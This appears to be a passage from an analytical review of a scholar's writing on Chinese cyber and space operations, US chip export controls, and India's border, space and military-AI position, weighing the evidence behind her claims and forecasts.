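Her most recent case is the breach at Viasat. Bloomberg Law's *Viasat Identified as Victim in China-Linked ‘Salt Typhoon’ Hack* (2025) relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Viasat then told Via Satellite (2025) that it had investigated unauthorised access through a compromised device and found no evidence of any effect on customers, but it didn't name the intruder. Forrester (2025) notes in *Viasat suffers satellite ‘hack’* that China firmly denies involvement in the Salt Typhoon campaign.

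Fairly strong evidence links the wider campaign to the Chinese state. In August 2025 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and its partners in several countries issued a joint advisory on hackers sponsored by the Chinese government. They connected the activity to three named Chinese companies that provide cyber services to the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They said it "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. So China was probably behind the Viasat breach, though the public evidence on that intrusion is limited.

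But nobody has reported that the intruders accessed a satellite. The campaign's known purpose was espionage. Rajagopalan herself writes that the hackers wanted phone records, including those of the two presidential candidates in 2024. Access to a satellite company could be useful for sabotage later, but the Viasat case doesn't demonstrate this.

A different attack on the same company illustrates her argument much better. CSIS's *The Satellite Encryption Gap* recounts how Russia attacked Viasat in 2022, just before its ground invasion of Ukraine, disabling customers' modems but leaving the satellite itself unharmed. It shows that a cyber attack can deprive an enemy of satellite communications at the start of a war, but it is evidence about Russia rather than China.

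Rajagopalan's older case is more doubtful. She writes that Chinese cyber attacks on satellites go back to 2007 and 2008, when intruders compromised two American satellites through a ground station in Norway. The commission's 2011 report describes four incidents:

| Date | Satellite | Interference | Did the intruder complete the steps needed to command it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 October 2007 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Not stated |
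| 20 June 2008 | Terra | 2 minutes or more | Yes, but sent no commands |
| 23 July 2008 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | No |
| 22 October 2008 | Terra | 9 minutes or more | Yes, but sent no commands |

Rajagopalan is right that someone reportedly gained the ability to control a satellite and did no harm, but she goes too far in attributing this to China. She writes that the United States didn't say who was responsible but stated that the nature of the attack pointed to China. That connection came from the commission, which said it included the incidents "not on the basis of specific attribution information" but because the techniques matched Chinese military writings. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, said, "we cannot attribute those two occurrences." China called the claim untrue, according to Redmond Magazine's *China Asserts No Involvement in US Satellite Hacks*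 (2011). The Norwegian station appears in press reports of the commission's draft but not in the final report.

In *Hacked Satellites?*, a critique from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Grego (2011) doubts that the incidents were necessarily hacking. NASA confirmed two "suspicious events" on Terra without saying what caused them. Grego also questions why China would target these satellites. Both monitor the environment at low resolution, much of their data is free, and China had operated a ground station that helped to collect Landsat data. An easy target would be useful for practice, and Rajagopalan suggests that China was testing its abilities, but success against a civilian satellite is weak evidence that the same method would work on a well-protected military one.

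She also thinks the intrusions were meant to send the United States a political message. This is hard to believe of the first one, because nobody noticed it until a similar event nine months later. The delay in noticing it fits much better with her point that cyber attacks are hard to detect.

Her third example is TIDRONE, a group that reportedly began targeting Taiwanese military and space companies in 2024. She gives even less evidence for this one. She describes the group only as "Chinese-speaking", which hints at who its members are but doesn't show that they work for the Chinese state.

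### What do the PLA's textbooks add?

Rajagopalan cites a 2012 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, *Lectures on the Science of Space Operations*, which is available in English in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* series. By her account, the book recommends "information blockades" in space warfare. Hackers and computer viruses would sabotage or paralyse the enemy's space systems, steal and alter data, and feed false information into satellite networks. This would also impair the weapons and forces that depend on those networks.

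She then says that "these capabilities are no longer theoretical", and gives the 2007 and 2008 incidents as the first evidence. This is close to circular. The commission connected the incidents to China because they resembled Chinese military writings, so they can't also be evidence that China has put such writings into practice. The textbook is good evidence that PLA scholars were thinking about cyber attacks on satellites, but showing that the PLA has carried one out would take other evidence, such as technical traces leading to a known Chinese unit.

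A book's author also matters. Grego points out that *Military Astronautics*, the commission's main source, was written by someone who had spent most of his career at a college for launch-site technicians and probably had little influence on doctrine. Rajagopalan's textbook comes from the PLA's leading research academy and deserves more weight, but it was 13 years old when she cited it, and a newer book was available.

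Jiang Lianju, who edited the *Lectures*, published *Introduction to Space Operations* in 2024. Burke uses it to show how PLA thinking has developed. The new book lists five types of space operation. One combines supplying satellite information to troops with *assurance*, which means keeping that information secure and available. Earlier PLA books described assurance as something the force needed but lacked.

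The passages Rajagopalan cites from the older book are about attacking an enemy's information, while the ones Burke discusses are about protecting China's own. Burke does expect the Aerospace Force to spend more time planning attacks, but China now has far more to lose in space than it did in 2012. An American attack on Chinese satellites could blind the missiles meant to keep American ships away. That risk may make Beijing more careful about starting a fight in space, or more eager to strike first if it thinks one is coming. PLA planners have little experience to guide them because, as Burke notes, no war has yet included tactical combat in space.

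## What does she conclude for the US–China rivalry and for India?

The PLA's plans for AI depend on advanced chips, and since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. In April 2024 Rajagopalan predicted that Washington was unlikely to relax its controls while the rivalry lasted. It relaxed them in December 2025, though not for the most advanced chips. Her conclusions for India are mostly about roads, troops and satellites. She warns that Chinese AI could weaken India's position at sea, but gives India very little advice on military AI.

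### What the chip controls are for

In her April 2024 column, Rajagopalan traces several rounds of US chip controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips made with American inputs, including chips made in Taiwan to an American design, to slow China's military modernisation. The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections. The October 2023 rule closed this loophole by dropping the connection test. The Commerce Department revised the rules again in late March 2024, and press reports said they would now affect laptops containing the restricted chips.

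The department justified the 2023 rule by arguing that advanced AI could make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and could help with radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive electronic warfare". In cognitive electronic warfare, software analyses an unfamiliar enemy signal and works out how to jam it, whereas an older system might fail if the signal isn't in its library. Rajagopalan uses this list to explain American concerns about the PLA. The list is Washington's case for its own policy, not independent evidence, but the PLA's requests for Nvidia chips in 2023 and 2024 support it.

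She also reports that China was replacing American processors in government computers. Under new guidelines, government and Party offices above the township level were to use "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. The first approved list included products from Huawei and Phytium, two Chinese companies that the United States had already blacklisted. The switch makes the Chinese state less dependent on Intel and AMD, but it probably does little for the PLA's AI, because office computer processors can't replace the specialised chips used to train large models.

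Western companies disliked the controls too. Nvidia once had 90 percent of China's market for AI chips, and its head, Jensen Huang, warned of a "permanent loss of opportunities" for American industry. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, thought the controls would force Chinese engineers to become very innovative. Both men had sales to lose, but Wennink's argument has some support in the column. SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, had produced a new 7-nanometre chip for Huawei despite the controls, and Washington responded by suspending the licences of dozens of American companies that supplied SMIC.

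### Did Washington hold firm?

Rajagopalan thought the United States was unlikely to "slow down or relax" the controls as long as the great-power rivalry continued and China kept using the technology to strengthen the PLA. She accepted that businesses might have a point about the economics, but expected political interests to win. Several decisions since then test her forecast:

| Date | Decision | Effect on the controls |
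| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulates access to advanced chips worldwide | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce that rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with 25 percent going to the US government | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review applications for such sales case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them | Looser |
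| 31 May 2026 | The department says Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence for advanced AI chips outside China too | Tighter |

The H200 decision contradicts her forecast. The rivalry continued and the PLA was still trying to use AI, so both of her conditions held, but Washington relaxed the controls anyway. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it was well above the limit set in 2023. Saying that politics still decided the matter because a president made the choice would make the forecast fit any outcome. She claimed that security would outweigh commerce, but here a company that wanted to sell got much of what it asked for.

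Her forecast does better on the newest chips. NewsX (2026) reports that the May guidance covers Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350x, which may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The problem apparently arose after the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. One unnamed industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, but a single anonymous source is not enough for a firm estimate. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had been buying them, "very likely at scale". Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

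Washington loosened its rules for an older chip and, five months later, tightened them for newer ones. Rajagopalan had treated the controls as a single policy that would keep getting stricter. She also didn't allow for a president who saw the chips partly as something to bargain with. For about a year, the controls may have been weaker in practice than on paper, which a forecast of official policy wouldn't cover.

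### Robotic submarines and India's navy

In her 2018 column on AI, Rajagopalan wrote that China's lead in the technology was not itself much of a concern for many countries. Her main worry for the region was the robotic submarines, which she thought could erode the traditional naval advantage of the United States, Japan and India.

For India, this would matter most in the Indian Ocean, which Chinese submarines have to travel much farther than India's to reach. Cheap uncrewed vessels could make it easier for China to keep a force there, provided they could navigate and communicate reliably over that distance. Rajagopalan doesn't discuss these problems.

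Rajagopalan notes that the United States was already planning its own very large unmanned submarines, with Boeing and Lockheed Martin working on them. It is therefore hard to say how much China would be responsible for the regional arms race she expected. She ends the column by observing that defence planners have one more thing to worry about, and doesn't say what India should build or buy.

Other Indian analysts have addressed the subject more directly. In 2020 Kartik Bommakanti, then her colleague at the Observer Research Foundation, wrote *A.I. in the Chinese Military*, a paper on the PLA's AI projects and their implications for India. Rajagopalan's long paper for the foundation that year was about Tibet.

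### The Himalayan border

*PLA Joint Exercises in Tibet* (Rajagopalan and Mohan, 2020) examines how the PLA trains near the Indian border and how quickly it could bring in more troops. After the reforms announced in 2015, a single Western Theatre Command took over responsibility for the border from two Chinese military regions. China had also built a fibre-optic network linking Tibet with the rest of the country and installed satellite terminals that feed its command system. These networks, which informatized warfare requires, serve the forces facing India.

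Speed of deployment matters as well. Rajagopalan writes that PLA mobilisation exercises in the area used to take six months and were possible only in summer, but the PLA can now deploy quickly and has practised doing so in any season. Many of the Indian troops responsible for the border were stationed in the plains of Assam, almost at sea level, and would have to acclimatise in stages before fighting at 9,000 feet or more. The two authors conclude that China might do better than India, at least at the start of a conflict. They also concede that no public report assesses how well the Chinese exercises went, so it is unclear whether the PLA's army and air force can fight together.

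This paper contains her most concrete advice to India:

- Give private companies incentives to build roads and other infrastructure near the border, since they won't go there without a profit.
- Create one authority under the Prime Minister's Office to track these projects, because too many agencies are involved.
- Set up a parliamentary committee on strategic infrastructure.
- Consider a single command structure for managing the border.

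She and Mohan also want India to work with like-minded partners in Asia. None of the advice is about AI, but it addresses a more basic problem, because better targeting software is of little use to a unit that can't reach the border in time.

Rajagopalan followed this with a column in The Diplomat on 3 March 2020. India and China had faced each other in 2017 at Doklam, a Himalayan plateau that both China and Bhutan claim, and that standoff ended peacefully. She warned that the next one "may have a different outcome". Only three months later, in June 2020, soldiers from the two countries fought in the Galwan Valley, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. Her warning was a good one, but the soldiers fought mostly by hand, with clubs and stones, so the clash provides little evidence about the tanks, aircraft and joint operations she had written about.

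She returned to the border in a May 2021 column, *China's PLA Upgrades Its Forces Along Disputed Border With India*. It lists new equipment for the PLA's Xinjiang Military Command, including light tanks suited to high plateaus, long-range rocket launchers and air-defence missiles. She concludes that China was determined to improve its forces there even while talks continued. The column doesn't mention AI or make any recommendations.

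Much of her evidence in 2021 comes from Chinese state media, such as the *Global Times* newspaper and the broadcaster CCTV. In 2020 she suggested that Beijing publicises its exercises in Tibet partly to send India a signal, and it may publicise new weapons for the same reason. Such reports are better evidence of what China wants India to notice than of how many weapons are in place or how well the crews can use them.

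Some evidence from outside the state media supports the claim of a Chinese build-up. *Chinese military upgrades near disputed Himalayan border viewed as provocative in India*, a South China Morning Post report, cites an Indian intelligence estimate that the PLA had expanded its troop housing within 100 kilometres of the de facto border from 20,000 places to 120,000 in two years. A researcher in Beijing confirmed that the PLA had expanded its barracks since Galwan, but did not confirm the numbers.

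India has also moved forces to the border. A brief from Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS, 2024) describes deployments of tanks, towed guns and self-propelled howitzers, increasingly backed by BrahMos and Pralay missiles for precision strikes. The Indian army also learned from the 2020 crisis that it needed better information about PLA movements. These steps match Rajagopalan's general call for India to strengthen its forces, but the 2020 clash is a more likely reason for them than her paper.

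### An arms race in space

In her September 2020 paper on China's military use of space, Rajagopalan warns that China's neighbours may follow it into an arms race there. India had already taken a large step in that direction in March 2019, when it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, twelve years after China's first successful test of this kind.

*China's Increasing Space Power and India–China Orbital Competitions*, an article on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, names Japan, Australia, South Korea, Britain, France, Iran and North Korea among the other countries investing in counterspace capabilities. This supports the idea that such weapons are spreading, but it is weaker evidence that China is the reason. Iran and North Korea are unlikely to be arming against China, and the United States and Russia have also tested anti-satellite weapons.

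Rajagopalan tends to see competition even in civilian plans. In *Will China's Tall Space Goals Spur Further Competition?* (2022), a column on a new Chinese white paper, she reviews China's plans to explore the Moon, Mars and Jupiter, and to build better rockets and a system to defend the Earth against asteroids. She welcomes the white paper as a step towards transparency, but concludes that the space race is "well and truly under way".

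A race to Mars isn't an arms race, though, and most of the goals she lists have no obvious military use. Her column gives less attention to the parts of the white paper that matter more for security. China said it would make its space systems harder to disable, and promised to prioritise communications satellites for Pakistan, India's main rival besides China. She also notes that it was unclear whether China would develop the asteroid defences with other countries, which is a reasonable concern because a spacecraft that can intercept an asteroid might be able to intercept a satellite. She gives India no advice in this column either.

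### Can states build these weapons and still ask for restraint?

By 2025 Rajagopalan was recommending much more. In her commentary on China's cyber operations, she says like-minded states urgently need to develop "advanced cyber, electronic warfare, and counterspace capabilities". She also wants Indo-Pacific countries to share threat information and strengthen their cyber defences together. But in the same newsletter she recommends an article on the hotlines and transparency measures that helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid war. She warns that growing military dependence on satellites increases the risk of escalation.

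If India, Japan and Australia all follow her advice, they will be taking part in the arms race she warned about in 2020. She doesn't address this directly, but her columns offer part of an answer. In April 2021, according to The Diplomat's summary of her column, her view was that progress would probably require small, technical agreements because large ones had proved too difficult. Seven months later, after Russia destroyed a satellite in a test, she warned that a lack of serious talks could push more states towards weapons in space, again according to the magazine's summary. Her experience advising a UN group on space weapons, which ended in 2019 without agreeing on a report, may have influenced her.

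Small agreements can coexist with an arms build-up. One example in the article she recommends is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies gave up no ships but accepted rules to avoid colliding or misreading each other's manoeuvres. A similar agreement for space could require a state to give notice before its satellite approaches another state's, while letting both sides keep their jammers.

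This works less well for the cyber weapons she discusses most. Two captains can see each other's ships, but as she points out, a satellite operator may not know that someone has broken into its network. A rule against such intrusions would therefore be very hard to check. She also doesn't say which counterspace weapons the like-minded states should build, although jamming, unlike missile debris, is reversible. Her argument would be more convincing if she asked for jammers and better defences and ruled out further missile tests that create debris.

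### India's chips, satellites and military AI

India's technology base limits how far it can follow this advice. In January 2022, Rajagopalan's column *India's Semiconductor Pursuit* examined a new government programme of more than $10 billion to attract chip and display factories. India then had only a few small chip facilities, which served strategic purposes. Vedanta and Tata had their own plans, and the government was reportedly talking to Taiwan about a factory. Rajagopalan thought India was making a major push, but doubted whether it could overcome "bureaucracy, red tape, and a capricious tax regulatory regime".

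Four years later, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, still called reducing dependence on imported chips a "critical imperative" in its roadmap *The Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), citing AI and defence among the reasons. India, like China, therefore has to plan its military AI around hardware that it mostly buys from others. Red tape isn't necessarily to blame for this, since chip factories take years to build anywhere.

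She was right about the direction of India's space policy. In *India's Space Priorities Are Shifting Toward National Security*, Rajagopalan (2022) expected security concerns, especially about China, to become a major driver of India's space goals. In *India's Space Policy*, a study from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Scholz (2026) finds that India wants technological sovereignty in military space and calls this "a race against time" because of India's rivalry with China. Suspicion of China now also affects commercial decisions. According to MP-IDSA's notice of an article by the analyst Ajey Lele, India decided against the Hong Kong satellite operator AsiaSat in 2026 because of the company's Chinese links. The Chinese group CITIC owns 50.5 percent of AsiaSat.

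India set up a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI project agency in 2019, and in July 2022 its defence minister presented 75 AI products for the armed forces. Like the PLA's requests to suppliers, the list of products is evidence of interest in AI rather than of an ability to use it in war.
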